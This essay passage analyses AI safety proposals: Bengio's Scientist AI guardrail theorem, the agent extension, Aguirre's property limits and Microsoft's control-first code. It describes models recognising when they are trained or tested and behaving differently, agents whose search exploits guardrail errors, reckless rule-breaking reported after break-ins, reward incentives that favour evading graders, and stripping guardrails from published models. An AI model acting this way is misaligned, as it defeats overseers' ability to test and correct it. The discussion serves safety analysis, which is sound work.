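Bengio and colleagues argue that major harm would take many errors that fit together. Suppose a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 people, with 100 risky replies to each. The guardrail would have to mistakenly let all 10,000 replies through. If 1% of possible predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence.

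The number would be very different if the errors had a common cause. A predictor that mistook emotional dependence for trust might pass all 10,000 replies for that reason alone. If one predictor in 1,000 made this mistake, the share would be 10⁻³.

The theorem itself sorts predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far they are from the training target. It then uses two quantities:

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's numbers are random.
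- C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band.

The result is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is instead 10¹², the upper bound is 1, which rules out nothing. The proof is short. The dangerous share of every band is at most C × R, so the dangerous share overall is too.

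The dispute is therefore about the size of C and R. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a random network's errors would be coordinated only by luck. They expect C to be modest because consequence-invariant training does not directly reward causing harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. They have not measured either quantity, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly in practice. Researchers could refute a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a failed search would not confirm it.

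The argument also assumes that nobody has slanted the data or the starting beliefs, and that a guardrail using perfect estimates would keep the total risk within the limit. It leaves out:

- people who use an honest predictor to do harm
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- agents built on the predictor
- several predictors that interact.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press statement that accompanied the paper in July, concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That is plausible for hidden goals, the only risk the argument covers, but it is not true of misuse, because a more accurate predictor is also more helpful to someone who has removed the guardrail and is making a toxin.

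### Turning the predictor into an agent

Buyers want agents, so Bengio has extended the plan. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in April 2026, he explained that a scaffold could use the predictor to estimate how likely each of many actions is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then carry out the best one. This amounts to replacing `report(best)` with `execute(best)` in Karnofsky's sketch of a tool.

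Bengio believes that similar mathematics can give such an agent a similar guarantee. He accepts that an agent trained separately from its guardrail might learn to find the guardrail's mistakes, so he proposes using one network both to choose actions and to estimate harm. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and developers would train it not to favour actions whose harm it cannot judge well. The July paper does not prove that this works, because agents built on the predictor are outside its scope. LawZero describes them as a direction of current research.

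Part of the argument should still hold after the change. If developers continue to train the predictor only on fixed data, it has no more incentive to mislead than before, and people can use it to predict the effects of the agent's plan.

The argument about coordinated errors is harder to apply to an agent built around the predictor. When the predictor only answers questions, its errors can line up only by chance. But an agent's scaffold searches for actions that score well, and an action can score well because the predictor has underestimated its harm, so the search can find the predictor's errors without any hidden goal. If the predictor wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, its errors are independent, and the search covers 2,000 harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

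Reliability estimates would help with plans the predictor is uncertain about, but they would miss plans it is confidently wrong about, which a search will also tend to find. Ordinary prediction errors, which the theorem does not cover, could therefore be a bigger danger for the agent than hidden goals. A guarantee for the agent would have to cover the search as well as the predictor.

### Evidence, cost and timing

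The case for Scientist AI is still almost entirely theoretical. In the one experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of ordinary language models during one sentence and asked the models which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes disturb networks in a similar way during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use this ability to tell that it is being trained. This matters for Scientist AI because a predictor that could recognise training might behave differently afterwards.

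LawZero plans two kinds of test. In one, it would train small models from scratch on the sorted data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. In the other, it would continue training a larger existing model with the new method and see whether it becomes less deceptive without becoming less capable. The second test is cheaper and would produce a more useful system, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to models trained from scratch.

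Bengio's team found that most of the openly available models it tried did worse on standard tests after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had prepared them for those tests. This is an obstacle to evaluating the team's new method, because a drop in scores would not show that the method had made a model less capable.

By April, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for more. Bengio thinks a full-scale model would cost billions. In the interview, he agreed that running an equally capable guardrail beside an existing agent would roughly double the computing cost, though he thought a guardrail that only predicts harm might need less computing. He expects better reasoning to make Scientist AI more capable than current models. The podcast's host, Robert Wiblin, doubted this because companies would then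 already have a reason to invest in it. Bengio answered that companies had not yet seen the mathematics and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods.

According to Wiblin, critics think the approach would be less sound in practice than on paper and might arrive too late to matter. He also presented the case for improving existing safeguards first. If patches could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would reduce it by four times as much as a perfect method that removed the last 10%. Bengio replied that society can pay for both, and that an early guardrail could allow time to develop a better one. He is right about the money, given how little LawZero has compared with AI companies. His reply is weaker on timing, because the version that could arrive soonest lacks the guarantee.

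A finished design would still need enforcement. Bengio pointed out that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is more likely than people losing control of it by accident, so he wants countries to agree to build advanced AI safely, share the benefits, and not use it to dominate one another.

### At most two of three properties

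Aguirre would let developers build systems with one or two of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, but not all three. An auction-bidding program has only autonomy, a small language model has only generality, and AlphaGo is highly capable but plays only one game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, so they need careful management. Aguirre thinks tools can be dangerous too, and describes the contrast between them and systems with all three properties as "a chainsaw, versus a pet tiger".

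This rule could allow the Scientist AI predictor, since the predictor is general and intelligent but has little autonomy. The agent Bengio wants to build from it would probably combine all three properties, which Aguirre would not permit.

For systems with some autonomy, Keep The Future Human asks for a guarantee that states the probability of failure and gives a reason to believe that figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, but testing alone can rarely establish them when failures are very rare. To be 95% confident that an off switch fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about 3 million uses without a failure (0.999999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even that would be weak evidence if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

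Aguirre therefore hopes for mathematical proofs, for example that a person can always shut a system down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he expects AI to help them prove such properties of the software around a model, and perhaps of the model itself. Bengio doubts that proof can cover harm in general because nobody can write "harm to people" as a formula, so his guardrail relies on descriptions in ordinary language. His own theorem does not meet Aguirre's standard as long as nobody can put a number on C × R.

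Governments would enforce the limit, partly by capping the computing power used for AI and by building security mechanisms into chips. They would first have to decide what counts as "high". The essay allows general systems at human level but not above it, but a model can be far better than people at one task and worse at another. The models in the 2026 break-ins worked unattended for many hours and could do many kinds of work, so two regulators could reasonably disagree about whether they had exceeded the limit.

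The limit is also easy to cross after an inspection. A general and intelligent chatbot lacks only autonomy, which a scaffold can supply. A cap on the computing power used for training would not detect the change, because adding a scaffold requires no new training. If the developer has published the model, anyone can do this, and can usually remove the safety measures too. Aguirre accepts that governments would therefore need to strongly restrict what developers release.

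### Control ranked above the task

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct lets a model act but limits what it may do to succeed. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

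That last requirement addresses the recklessness that Anthropic found in its models after the break-ins. But a model that mistakes its surroundings for a simulation, as those models did, can break a rule without concluding that it applies.

Microsoft would also have to train its models to follow the written ranking, which would otherwise have no effect on their behaviour. Suppose that training gives a model 1 point for finishing a task and takes away 5 points whenever a grader catches it breaking a rule. If the grader catches 10% of violations, a model that breaks the rule to finish earns 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points on average, while a model that honestly fails earns 0. Training would then favour breaking the rule, even though the code forbids it. To reverse this, the grader would have to catch more than 20% of violations, or the penalty would have to exceed 10 points.

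Microsoft enforces the code on itself, so it could relax the ranking if competitors' agents finished more tasks. There is no evidence yet of how well models would follow the code. Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time of publication. It intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has since described a control that depends less on training. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026), he argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task. If engineers build the stop outside the model, as Perez recommends, it can work even when the model has not learned the code, provided somebody notices the problem in time.
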